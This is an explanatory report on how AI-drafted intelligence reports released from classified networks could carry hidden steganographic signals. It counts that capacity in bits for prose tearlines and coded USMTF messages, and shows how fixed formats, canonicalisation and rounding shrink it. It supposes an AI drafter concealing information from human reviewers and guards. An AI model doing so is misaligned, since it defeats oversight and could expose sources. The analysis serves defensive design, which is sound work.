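# Fixed formats and vocabularies for AI-drafted reports released from classified networks

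## How a releasable report can carry a hidden signal, and how its room is counted

Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep classified information on computer networks that have no ordinary link to the public internet. The United States runs separate networks for top-secret, secret and unclassified material. People on a lower network often need some of the information held on a higher one. For example, a patrol should be warned of an ambush even if it cannot be told how the warning was obtained. So someone on the more highly classified network (the high side) writes a version fit for wider reading, a reviewer checks it, and the approved text crosses to the less protected network (the low side), a step called the release. A guard, which is a device or program between the two networks, may also inspect the file and pass only what meets its rules.

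The reviewer looks for statements that the low side may not have. This works well against a careless drafter but poorly against one that smuggles information out, because a text also carries information in the choices behind it. Two friends can agree that a letter opening with "My dear" means yes and one opening with "Dear" means no, and a censor who reads for meaning will find nothing wrong with either. Steganography means hiding a message so that outsiders do not notice there is one. In the textbook example, which Gustavus Simmons set out in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through messages that a warden reads. The reviewer of a released report is in the warden's position and misses the hidden signal, which is information in the drafter's choices that someone reading for meaning does not see.

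A fixed format limits a report to one form and certain words, which leaves the drafter few choices that could carry a hidden signal. How many remain depends on the format, and a strict one may also leave out information the reader needs.

Suppose an agency intercepts a radio message and learns from it that 10 to 14 trucks have gathered at a depot. The intercept places the trucks in a 100-metre map square and gives the time to within 5 minutes either way. A unit on the low side needs the position, time and number, but it must not learn that they came from an intercept, because word could reach the trucks' owners, who would then change their radios or ciphers.

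### Why an AI drafter is a different case

A human analyst who has read the intercept could hide a signal too. Agencies deal with that risk by vetting analysts, and an analyst would also find it slow and awkward to write a paragraph that reads naturally while following a code. A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) by a calculation over everything in its input, so if the intercept is in the input, any of those picks could depend on it. The model can do this in every report it drafts without taking noticeably longer.

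A human spy must also agree on a code with whoever will read it. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so a copy on the low side might recognise a convention that nobody sent it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence for this. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked other models to recover a secret from the text. Models built on GPT-4.1 came closer to matching the trained model's success than models built on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models of one family may share habits that help them decode each other's text, but say that stricter guardrails in the newer model could also explain the result.

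A model can also infer sensitive information from its sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, gave a hypothetical case. An AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected, and infers which units will be unready over the next 60 days, an assessment that no single document contains. An AI drafter may therefore have inferred secrets that no one has yet marked as secret, and the reviewer has no list to check them against.

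None of this shows that a model would hide anything. If one did, the cause could be a person who had tampered with its training, or the training itself. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, explain how training alone might lead to it. Human writers rarely encode messages in their phrasing, so a model that only imitated them would rarely do it either. But reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can teach it behaviour that is uncommon in human text, much as AlphaGo came to play Go better than the people whose games it had learned from. If a model happens to hide information in a way that earns reward, training can reinforce the behaviour. In an older case that Roger and Greenblatt cite, CycleGAN, a network that converts pictures from one style to another and back, learned to hide faint information in the converted picture,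 which made the original easier to restore.

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that current language models have "only nascent steganographic capabilities". They based this on tests that other researchers had published in 2025, and in their own experiments they had to simulate hidden reasoning because they lacked models that could do it well unaided. Models have improved quickly since those tests, so the finding may already be somewhat out of date. Models also hide signals better when they are trained to. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, to pass one of 18 values to itself through the opening sentence of its answer, and in four of six training runs it learned to use the code accurately.

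### AI drafting on classified networks in 2026

The clearest public statement about AI drafting comes from the CIA. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also described AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms that would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Other accounts make stronger claims about that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the work of AI with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous but notes Ellis's assurance that people will go on making the important decisions.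 Defense One's more modest version of his remarks is safer to rely on. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, already labels its AI products.

The Pentagon runs commercial models on its classified systems as well as its unclassified ones, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported. After a contract dispute the department was replacing Anthropic's models there with those of other companies, and in September its technology chief, Emil Michael, put the move at about 90% complete. He said that users of the Maven Smart System, a platform by the company Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. Some of the work on Maven is drafting. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Portuguese-language relay of BBC reporting, has analysts feeding satellite and drone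 imagery into language models, which helped to identify targets and wrote summaries that went up the chain of command. (It also has Anthropic's Claude in use on Maven until shortly before the final break, whereas Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier. The conflict is about which model did the work.)

The largest user numbers come from a different system, the Pentagon's chatbot portal GenAI.mil. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that the portal had 1.5 million users by June and that officials spoke proudly of writing reports to Congress with AI. But the ChatGPT version added to the portal in August is approved only for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The user numbers are evidence of demand for AI drafting, but they are little evidence about classified networks,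 where the department is still working out its approach. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* summarises a memorandum of 27 October 2026 that orders a study of how to adopt commercial AI on those networks, including the security approvals vendors would need.

AI may also soon help decide what is secret. In October the deputy defence secretary ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to manage classification. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) quotes Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, who saw real benefits but asked whether the system might misclassify and share something sensitive without anyone catching the mistake. Human review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative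 AI* (2026), published in June in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A reviewer who finds a draft fluent and convincing has little reason to change its wording, so any signal hidden in that wording goes through intact.

None of these accounts gives the share of classified reports that AI drafts or describes an AI writing a report specifically for release to a lower network. The worry about release assumes a small step beyond known practice, since models already draft on the high side and people there already send reports to lower networks.

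### Layout, wording and content

A drafter's choices fall into three groups, which correspond roughly to the structural, syntactic and semantic types of steganography in Anwar and colleagues' paper.

The drafter's layout choices are the order of the items, the paragraph breaks, the punctuation and the date format. The truck report, for example, can give the position before or after the time. These choices are the easiest to remove, since a program can impose a single order and style without interpreting the text.

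A wording choice is a choice between equivalent expressions. Trucks may be "at" the depot or "located at" it, and a sentence may start with the trucks or with the depot. A program that removes such choices must know which expressions are equivalent, which is hard because two phrases can mean the same thing in one context but not in another.

Content choices determine which facts and judgements the report states. The drafter might give the number of trucks as 12, as 10 to 14, or as "at least 10", mention the weather, or call the gathering unusual. Each of these could be true, or at least defensible, so a reviewer who compared the draft with the intercept would have no grounds for striking it out. A second model that rewrites the draft but keeps its meaning will also keep these choices. Tone is closely related to content, and Anwar and colleagues trained a model whose summaries of loan applications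 conveyed the decision through tone alone.

Wording and content are not always easy to tell apart. A workable test is whether a careful reader would believe anything different if the phrasing changed. Choosing between "about a dozen trucks" and "10 to 14 trucks" is a choice of content, even though the two look like phrasings of one fact, because a reader deciding how many vehicles to send against the trucks could act differently on each.

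### Counting the room

Suppose that, for a given set of facts, a reviewer would accept any of N different texts. The drafter and a reader on the low side have agreed beforehand which text stands for which message. When a text arrives, the reader learns that it is this one of the N and nothing further, so the pair can tell apart at most N messages. One bit tells apart two messages, two bits tell apart four, and b bits tell apart 2^b. The most that the text can carry is therefore

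log₂ N bits,

which is its hidden capacity. With the 18 opening sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration, N is 18 and the capacity is about 4.2 bits. Independent choices multiply the number of texts, and so their bits add. Four layouts, eight wordings and five versions of the content make 160 texts and about 7.3 bits, which is 2 plus 3 plus 2.3.

A drafter reaches this ceiling only by using all N texts equally often. If some of the texts are rare in honest reports, equal use would look odd, so a cautious drafter will use each text only as often as it appears in honest reports. The signal can then carry no more than the entropy of honest reports, a measure of how unpredictable they are, which is always log₂ N or less. But no statistical test on the texts can then detect the signal. Anwar and colleagues, who cite earlier work on such schemes, consider natural language unpredictable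 enough to give ample room for them.

N depends on the reviewer as well as on the language. A reviewer who sees only the draft might pass a report of 3 trucks or of 40, because nothing in either looks secret, while one who holds the intercept would reject both because neither matches it. A drafter willing to state falsehoods can hide much more information from the first reviewer, so checking the facts reduces hidden capacity even before anyone designs a format.

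A format cuts it further by canonicalization. A program takes whatever the drafter wrote and converts every equivalent version to a single permitted one, the canonical form. Many texts then become one, and the differences among them never reach the low side. If M is the number of distinct canonical reports that the reviewer would accept, what remains is

log₂ M bits.

If the conversion is complete, M comes entirely from content choices, because layout and wording choices add nothing. Suppose the form has a box for the number of trucks that accepts one whole number. The intercept allows any number from 10 to 14, so the drafter can choose among five values, which gives 2.3 bits. If another box takes the time to the minute, the 5 minutes of uncertainty on either side allow 11 values, or 3.5 bits. Together, the two boxes allow 55 acceptable reports, or about 5.8 bits, even though the form contains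 no prose.

The form requires more precision than the evidence supports, so several values can be acceptable. A tie-break rule removes that choice by selecting one of them, such as the middle of the range. Alternatively, the form could require both ends of the range exactly as they appear in the record, which also shows the reader how uncertain the number is. Either approach leaves only one acceptable entry for each of the two boxes.

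When a program generates the whole report from a verified record, M falls to 1, because the same record always yields the same text. The drafter writes none of that text, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits in which to hide a signal. But if an AI system filled in the record and nobody compared the entries with the intercept, the system's choices in the record carry over into the report. If the system also decides whether to send a report on a given day, that decision adds one more bit.

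A drafter who can hide 5.8 bits in each report can hide 29 bits in five reports and 580 in a hundred. An eight-digit map reference, which places something within 10 metres inside a 100-kilometre square, takes 26.6 bits, so five truck reports could carry one. Lawrence reports that Wallin describes a related effect without a hidden signal, in which an adversary can surmise something sensitive from many separate pieces of declassified data. A limit per report therefore means little unless the number of reports is also limited, or at least counted.

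Bits measure the room for a hidden signal, not the damage it could do. Anwar and colleagues make the general point that a single bit can matter greatly if a decision depends on it, while a large volume of unused information may change nothing. For the trucks, the most sensitive fact is whether the source was an intercept, and one bit is enough to signal yes or no.

### How much room ordinary prose has

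Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of free text written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They had it answer a varied set of instructions and, at each token, computed the entropy of its probabilities for what would come next. This is zero when only one token is possible and one bit when the choice is even between two. The total averaged 783 bits per answer, and the answers averaged 1,274 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English), which comes to about 0.6 bits per byte. Answers to mathematics questions, where one might expect less freedom, had nearly the same rate, with 521 bits in 807 bytes.

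The sum counts all of the model's choices, from which example to give to whether to write "big" or "large". It therefore measures content, wording and layout together, for questions that often left the content wide open. There would be less room in a report where an intercept fixes the facts. The figure also describes one old model's habits, and a newer model may be more or less predictable. A reviewer would also accept many texts that Llama would almost never write. The figure is still useful as an order of magnitude, and it puts a page of 3,000 characters at some 1,800 bits. That is a ceiling on what could go in, and much less may come out after a rewrite, since in the same paper a weaker model's paraphrase limited the tested schemes to about 3 bits per thousand bytes.

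Separating wording from content requires fixing the meaning and counting the ways to express it. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, did this for machine translation, where a scoring program should recognise every correct translation of a sentence but usually has only a few to compare with. They took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, 24 words long on average, and asked annotators to build up the English equivalents piece by piece. An annotator would list the ways to say "prime minister" (such as "premier" or "head of government"), use that list to build the ways to say "the Italian prime minister", and continue up to the full sentence. Annotating each sentence took two hours or more.

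For the Arabic sentences, the median number of translations per sentence was 1.5 million for a single annotator, 47 million for two together, and 21 billion for all of them. When Dreyer and Marcu also let phrases from different annotators combine within a sentence, the medians rose to 210 billion for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese. The counts that pool all annotators equal about 34 to 40 bits per sentence, or around 1.5 bits per word.

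The count is too high in that some of these versions are not good English, but it also misses many acceptable ones. Translations that other people had produced independently were usually absent from the sets, and matching them to one that was present took changes equal to 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. The missing variants were often trivial, such as "this" for "that". The count also rose steeply with each added annotator, which suggests that more wordings remained to be found. The true number of acceptable wordings is therefore probably larger than the count.

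A 60-word truck report in free prose would be about 360 bytes long. At Llama's rate, it could hide about 220 bits. At Dreyer and Marcu's rate, which counts only different ways of saying the same thing, it could hide between 85 and 100. Both estimates may be too high, because routine military prose is more formulaic than most writing. But even 85 bits would hold three eight-digit map references, and every statement in the report could still be true and fit for release.

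## Tearline reports: releasing the substance without the source

American intelligence agencies already have a standard way of writing for readers on less classified networks. A tearline is the part of an intelligence report that gives its substance without revealing sources and methods. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, explains that the agency holds back the most sensitive parts of the document so that readers can tear off the rest, "literally or figuratively", and pass it on. In 2004, Congress told the president to issue guidelines for sharing information in its most shareable form and named tearlines as one way to do it.

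The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which dates from September 2012. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. The directive still appears to be in force. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, maintains a list called *Intelligence Community Directives*, with entries up to March 2025. It records no amendment or replacement for Directive 209, though it does for many others. ODNI's own list, also called *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directive 209 under a notice that all these policies are under review. ODNI has since archived that page and no longer updates it, so a more recent change is possible.

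### What Directive 209 requires

ODNI defines a tearline as a portion of a report that conveys the main points of a more secret one but leaves out anything that would identify sensitive sources, methods or operations. A tearline has looser limits than the original on who may receive it and, when possible, a lower classification. Some tearlines are therefore still classified, while others are unclassified and can go to a town police force.

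The writer must keep the facts and judgements consistent with the original. The 2017 version of companion directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, also requires a sanitised report to match the original's confidence levels and language about probability. If the original calls an attack likely, the tearline cannot call it almost certain.

A tearline can be consistent with the original and still omit much of it. Directive 209 has eight categories of information that the writer may leave out:

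- details that identify a source, and the operational information around them
- counterintelligence information
- foreign government information that came with specific restrictions
- covert action information
- information from sensitive liaison sources, such as a foreign partner service
- sensitive compartmented information, which agencies confine to people with a particular clearance
- anything that a court order bars from release
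- anything that an agency head exempts, with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence

Agencies should generally attach a tearline to any report that contains threat information. They must do so if the report is also marked ORCON (originator controlled), although National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief and a few other kinds of product are exempt. If a report has no tearline, or its tearline omits something useful, a recipient agency can request a new one. It sends the request to a named contact at the originator (the agency that produced the report) and must state the intended use and readers.

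The originator generally has seven calendar days to respond to a routine request, and must respond to an urgent one within 24 hours. For an urgent request, the requester must justify the urgency, and the threat to the United States or its people must be imminent or immediate. The requester can propose wording, which the originator must try to accommodate, but nobody may use it until the originator approves it. An originator that refuses a request must give its reasons. The requester can then appeal to the head of the originator's agency, and agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

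### Many rules for content, few for wording

Almost all of these rules concern which facts and judgements a tearline may state. The body is ordinary prose, and Directive 209 prescribes no sentence pattern, order of facts, length or word list for it. Only the classification markings follow a fixed system. ODNI's chief information officer must issue standards for machine-readable markings so that tearlines can move between networks automatically. A guard could use these markings to check that a file is marked for release, but the check would not examine the text under the marking. Directive 208 assigned an ODNI official to write standards or guidelines for tearlines. These could set a stricter format, although their stated purpose is to make products more useful to readers.

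The content rules also leave the drafter choices. The consistency rule excludes false statements, but there may be several true ones to choose from. The drafter can also include or omit any fact that is fit for release but not essential. Five such facts give 32 possible combinations, which is 5 bits before any choice of wording.

An honest writer has good reasons to omit or blur some facts. For example, a position accurate to 100 metres and a time accurate to 5 minutes might suggest an intercept, so a careful writer could give only the district and the morning. A reviewer who sees the vaguer version cannot tell from the text whether the writer was protecting the source or sending a signal, so the protective rule gives a dishonest drafter some cover.

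The directive's safeguards are for a writer who might reveal too much through carelessness or poor judgement. In 2012 that writer was a vetted human, so none of this is a flaw in the directive as ODNI conceived it.

### The one closed field

Directive 209 contains one field with a fixed set of values, source credibility. When agencies issue unevaluated threat information that identifies specific US persons, targets or places inside the country, or methods of attack, they must include an unclassified tearline that indicates how credible the source is. The writer uses "undetermined" if there is too little information to assess the source, and "potentially credible" if the reporting agency has a basis for judging it credible.

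A field with two possible values can carry at most one bit. This one usually carries less, because the definitions largely determine which term to use. A reviewer who knows what information the agency has about the source can tell which term fits, so the drafter has a free choice only in borderline cases. Those cases will occur, because the directive sets no threshold for what counts as "a basis".

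However, agencies must also include all the available context on the source's credibility that they can give without revealing sources or methods, and they write this context in prose. A drafter limited to one bit in the field may be able to encode dozens in the sentence beside it.

Neither of the two terms fits a source that the agency has reason to distrust. Such a source would presumably be labeled "undetermined", and a police chief could not tell it from one that nobody had yet assessed. The explanatory sentence can make the difference clear, but a format that removed the sentence to save bits would need a third term for doubtful sources. With three values, the field could carry up to 1.6 bits.

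### The truck report as a tearline

Suppose the intercept report on the trucks reads as follows: "Radio intercept places 10 to 14 trucks at the depot at grid 482 917 at 0620 on 4 May, give or take 5 minutes. This is unusual for the site." A tearline might be:

> At about 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were at the depot at grid 482 917. The gathering is unusual for this site. Source: potentially credible.

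Directive 209 would not require the last line for a depot abroad, but the line is included to show how a closed field compares with the prose around it. The table lists some of the choices the drafter can still make.

| Part of the tearline | Other versions that could pass review | Kind of choice | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, number, position | The same facts in any other order | Layout | 6 |
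| "were at" | "had gathered at", "were located at", "stood at" | Wording | 4 |
| "10 to 14 trucks" | "about 12", "at least 10", "up to 14" | Content | 4 |
| "about 0620" | "between 0615 and 0625", "by 0625", "early in the morning" | Content | 4 |
| "at grid 482 917" | The depot's name, with no grid reference | Content | 2 |
| "The gathering is unusual for this site." | No second sentence | Content | 2 |
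| "potentially credible" | "undetermined", if the grounds for trust are thin | Content | 2 |

If every combination were acceptable, these choices would give 3,072 tearlines, or about 11.6 bits. The closed field accounts for one of those bits. A program that allowed only one order and one verb would still leave 128 versions, or 7 bits.

The list is also far from complete. It has four ways to say that the trucks were at the depot, and a patient annotator could find many more. At Dreyer and Marcu's rate of around 1.5 bits per word, the 25 words in the tearline's first two sentences would hold nearly 40 bits in wording alone. The true figure is probably lower because a grid reference has no synonyms.

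A stricter reading of the rules would remove a few entries. "At least 10" and "up to 14" each give only one end of a range that the original gives in full, so a reviewer could object under Directive 208 that the uncertainty no longer matches the original's. But the reviewer would have to choose to apply the rule that strictly, and most readers would see nothing wrong with either phrase.

### What the originator's review can catch

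The originator holds the intercept and can compare every statement in the tearline with it. It would reject a draft that turned a cautious judgement into a confident one. It would also reject a draft saying the drivers "reported" reaching the depot, because the verb hints at a radio call. Since the originator knows how it obtained the information, it can recognise clues to the source that an outside reviewer would miss. It may also remember earlier tearlines based on the same source and notice that another would give the source away.

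This review therefore works well against false statements and recognisable clues, but it does little about the choice between true versions. If the reviewer asked why the draft had "about 12" instead of the range, a reasonable answer would be that it is shorter, but each alternative could be justified equally well. The reviewer would need to know the code or find a pattern by comparing many tearlines with their originals, and a cautious drafter would avoid leaving a pattern.

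A reviewer who put the draft aside and wrote a new tearline from the intercept would destroy any signal in the wording. But under the procedure for requests, originators have to look for ways to accommodate the requester's proposed language. If an AI system at the requesting agency had written that language, much of its phrasing could reach the low side unchanged. Under a procedure for sensitive terrorism sources, the National Counterterrorism Center convenes the agencies concerned to work out the wording together. A signal would be less likely to survive that process, because little of any one drafter's phrasing is likely to remain. Such a meeting would be hard to justify for a routine report about trucks.

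A 24-hour deadline also gives a reviewer less time to compare a draft with its source, and readers of urgent tearlines are the most likely to act at once. For routine requests, a drafting system that also controlled when replies went out could pick any of seven days, which could add as much as 2.8 bits to a signal. Because recipients can ask for content that an earlier tearline omitted, one intercept may lead to several releases, each of which could carry a signal.

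### What readers lose

Readers might complain that tearlines are too vague or arrive too late. No published study seems to test either complaint on tearlines specifically. The nearest evidence is about intelligence products for state and local officials in general, and most of it predates Directive 209.

The most useful figures are in the *2010 Report on the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group (ITACG)* by the Program Manager, Information Sharing Environment, a federal official who monitored the group's work. The ITACG placed state, local and tribal officers alongside federal counterterrorism analysts. Part of their job was to find classified products that local services could use and ask the originators to lower the classification. Between October 2009 and September 2010 they made 74 requests. Originators granted 58, or 85% of those they had decided, and refused ten because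 of source sensitivities. Six were still pending. Downgrading a product, like writing a tearline, requires the originator to judge what it can release without exposing a source, though the two are not quite the same. The figures do not show how long the decisions took or how much detail the originators removed first.

In the summer of 2010, federal officials also questioned the directors of fusion centers, which are offices where state, local and federal agencies pool information about threats. Most centers had seen distinct improvements in the federal intelligence they received. The directors said it was more frequent, relevant and concise, but they still wanted it sooner. In a separate Department of Homeland Security (DHS) survey, the vast majority of customers rated the department's products "very important" or "critical" to their work. About 70% of responses came from state, local, tribal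 and private-sector readers. The ratings could be too favourable, because people who find a product useless may not bother to fill in a form about it.

An audit by the DHS inspector general gives some further support to the complaint about lateness. According to a summary by Privacy SOS, an advocacy group, the audit found delays of many months in getting finished intelligence reports, and sometimes nearly a year passed before information went out. Some fusion center analysts turned to the FBI because the DHS process was so cumbersome. More people handle a finished report than a tearline. A seven-day limit would be a large improvement on these delays, but there are no public figures on how often originators meet it.

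There is less evidence for vagueness. For *Information Sharing* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at ten fusion centers. It chose the centers based on their location, their maturity and whether a DHS intelligence officer worked there, and it warned that the answers might not apply to other centers. GAO found that by August 2010 DHS had finalised a statement of information needs for only 9 of the 50 states. A writer who does not know what the reader needs may well leave it out, even with no source to protect, but GAO did not test whether this happened.

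Members of Congress put the readers' case more bluntly. *Making Homeland Security Intelligence Work for State, Local, and Tribal Partners* (2008) records a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing at which Dave Reichert, a congressman with 33 years in law enforcement, said the federal system seems "overly bureaucratic and very secretive" to local police. The subcommittee's chair, Jane Harman, wanted local forces to understand what a warning meant, what to look for and what to do, a standard that a tearline giving only a place and a time would not meet.

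The case for these omissions is still strong. If the trucks' owners learned of the intercept, the unit that received this warning might not get another. A foreign service that saw its information in a police bulletin might stop sharing. Many readers also lose little by not knowing the source. A patrol that only has to avoid the depot needs the position and the time. But an analyst weighing the tearline against a conflicting report needs to know whether the two share a source, and the tearline may not include that.

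### Tearlines and AI drafting

No agency appears to have announced a project that uses AI to draft tearlines, and the articles in Semafor and The Decoder about the CIA's AI plans do not mention tearlines. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no such project exists, since agencies have little reason to publicise one.

The task would suit a language model well because the input is a finished report, the output is a few sentences, and the directive lists what to leave out. The 24-hour deadline is another reason to automate the first draft.

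A faster draft would not shorten the approval, though. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an analyst can now get machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies, sourcing checks or product approval. Some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If agencies treated the originator's review of tearlines as another delay to cut, they would weaken the only step at which someone compares the text with the classified information it is based on.

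*Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports a NATO official's view that the alliance still lacks the policies it needs to share AI-generated intelligence. The official said its 32 members share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. An allied officer who receives an AI-drafted tearline may therefore have no agreed way to learn that a model wrote it.

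## Fixed message-text formats: what coded fields close and what they leave open

The credibility rating in a tearline is a single closed field in a paragraph of prose. Armed forces also send messages made up almost entirely of such fields. The American standard for these messages, the United States Message Text Format (USMTF), specifies what each type of report contains, in what order, and which entries each field accepts. The standard is meant to let people and computers in different services read the messages, but it also removes most of a drafter's choices about layout and wording.

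### How a formatted message is built

The writer first picks a message type, such as a casualty report or a statement of logistic requirements. Each type consists of sets, which are short groups of related fields. A set opens with an identifier, a slash separates one field from the next, and a double slash ends the set. Some sets are mandatory and others optional. In a coded field, the writer may enter only what the standard allows, such as a code from a list, a number of up to two digits, or a date in a specified format.

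The truck report might look like this. It uses the USMTF layout, but the message type and most of the set names are fictional.

```
MSGID/VEHREP/HQ NORTH/017//
TIME/040620ZMAY//
LOC/AB4823791764//
VEH/TRUCK/12//
ACT/ASSEMBLING//
RMKS/GATHERING IS UNUSUAL FOR THIS SITE//
```

The second line gives the time as 0620 on 4 May. In the third, the letters AB stand for a 100-kilometre map square, and the ten digits after them give the trucks' position within it to the nearest metre. The last set, remarks, takes free text.

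NATO has a close counterpart. According to *app11 and adatp3*, a page by Systematic, which sells software for such messages, the content of a NATO message is only what the writer puts in the fields. Since 2008 these messages have had two forms, the original one with slashes and another in XML, a general-purpose format that puts each value between named tags. The two forms correspond one to one, so a program can convert between them without losing anything.

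USMTF also has an XML version, with separate rule files for messages, sets, fields and composites (entries with several parts, such as a date with a time). Neushul (2020), in *USMTF XML SCHEMA DESIGN*, explains that the board in charge of USMTF adopted the design rules of the National Information Exchange Model, a common American scheme for sharing data. The rules exist in one version for people and another for machines, and the machine version is used for the testing that secure exchange requires. Programmers who build a guard can therefore load the rules instead of copying them out of a manual.

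The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets USMTF policy in an instruction, currently CJCSI 6241.04E. The detailed rules are in a military standard, MIL-STD-6040. A notice from the Department of Defense (2003) announced that the standard was approved for use throughout the department, with a new version every 31 March, and limited its distribution to government agencies and their contractors. NPFC's *U. S. Message Text Format (USMTF) Description* (2009), a later edition, runs to 315 pages and covers both the slash form and the XML form. Systematic describes a newer arrangement in which messages have version numbers and are released when a configuration control board approves them. Because distribution is restricted, outsiders can learn how the format works but not, for most fields, exactly which values it permits.

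### What a guard can check

A guard can test a message like this without understanding it. It splits the text into sets and fields at the slashes or tags, and confirms that the message type exists and that the mandatory sets are there in the right order. Then it checks whether ASSEMBLING is on the list of activities, whether the number of trucks is a whole number from 1 to 99, and whether 0620 is a real time of day. A sentence inserted into the vehicle field would fail.

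New Zealand's security manual treats such messages as a separate case. In *Data Import and Export* (2025), the Government Communications Security Bureau sets rules for "highly formatted textual data" that leaves a classified network through a gateway. Agencies must check the protective markings and the type and range of each value, use a purpose-built filter, and audit the logs at least monthly. The bureau reasons that data in this form is less likely to contain hidden data or classified content, but it says only that the risk is "partially reduced". It warns that less structured text can contain hidden data and can be more sensitive as a whole than any of its parts.

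Australia used to make a similar but more precise distinction. *ISM-0669*, an unofficial history of one rule in the Australian manual, gives wording from 2010 for formatted text with "no free-text fields" in which every field has a predefined set of permitted values. The truck message would not meet that definition because it includes remarks. By December 2021 the rule no longer mentioned formatted text and covered every export from a secret or top-secret system. A year later it no longer required format checks either.

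The current version of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) requires a valid digital signature and a keyword search of all text for manual exports, such as those on a memory stick. Separate guidelines cover filtering at gateways. A coded message and a five-page essay therefore face the same minimum checks. A keyword search helps against careless spills, but someone can hide a signal in text without using a forbidden word. The guidelines also require a "trustworthy source" to review each export from a secret or top-secret system. That source can be a person or a system, so a security chief could in principle authorise an AI model to do the review.

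Some guards change messages as well as checking them. Radiant Mercury is the best-known American example, and *Automatic information sanitizer* (2002), a US patent application, explains how such a system can work. A message processor splits the incoming message into fields and applies if-then rules to them. A rule can replace, delete or round a value, strip out free text, or send the whole message to a human operator. The rules depend on who will receive the message, so one report may leave in several versions. In the application's example, the system removes the time-of-intercept field before sending the message. A separate output guard checks the result. The sequence of rules is generally under two-person control, which means one person proposes a change and another approves it.

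Besides speed, the applicants wanted uniformity, because manual work introduces "human subjectivity and inconsistency". Uniformity is more useful than speed against hidden signals. The system canonicalizes each message by extracting its values and building a new message from them, which is easy when each code has only one spelling. The values still get through, including any the drafter chose for a bad reason.

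### Counting the truck report

Suppose an AI system fills in the fields from an intercept, and a reviewer who also has it rejects any entry that the intercept does not support. The amount of hidden information the message can carry depends on how many different versions the reviewer would accept.

Most of the drafter's freedom is in the position field. The intercept gives only a 100-metre map square, which fixes the first three digits of each half of the map reference, 482 and 917. The field holds five digits in each half, so the drafter can choose the last two freely. That allows 10,000 positions, or 13.3 bits of choice, all inside the correct square. A reviewer could object that nobody knows the position to the metre, but could not call any particular one of the 10,000 wrong.

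The time (11 possible minutes) and the number of trucks (five possible values) add 5.8 bits, as in the earlier count. If the list of activities includes both ASSEMBLING and HALTED, and each describes the trucks equally well, that choice adds 1 bit. Multiplying these choices gives 1.1 million acceptable messages, or about 20 bits. This is a large improvement over the same report in 60 words of free prose, which had room for at least 85 bits. But two coded messages could still carry an eight-digit map reference for something secret.

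The remarks field undoes the improvement. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate of 0.6 bits per character, 200 characters of remarks add about 120 bits, six times the capacity of all the coded fields together.

These figures assume a reviewer who compares the message with the intercept. A guard at the boundary normally has only the message, so it would pass any permitted value, true or false. There are 10 billion one-metre positions in a 100-kilometre square (33.2 bits), 1,440 minutes in a day (10.5 bits), 99 possible numbers of trucks (6.6 bits) and, with a list of 16 activities, 16 possible entries in that field (4 bits). A drafter willing to invent every value could therefore encode about 54 bits, even without remarks.

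### Rounding to what the evidence supports

The easiest way to shrink these numbers is to stop requiring digits that nobody knows. The format could give the position in six digits instead of ten, round the time to the nearest quarter-hour, and report the number of trucks as a band such as 10–19. If two activity codes fit, a tie-break rule could require the drafter to use the one that comes earlier in the list.

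| Field | Entries that pass review | Bits | New rule | Entries that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 10,000 | 13.3 | 100-metre grid | 1 |
| Time | 11 | 3.5 | Nearest quarter-hour | 2 |
| Number of trucks | 5 | 2.3 | Bands of ten | 1 |
| Activity | 2 | 1.0 | Earlier code in the list | 1 |
| All four together | 1,100,000 | 20.1 | | 2 |

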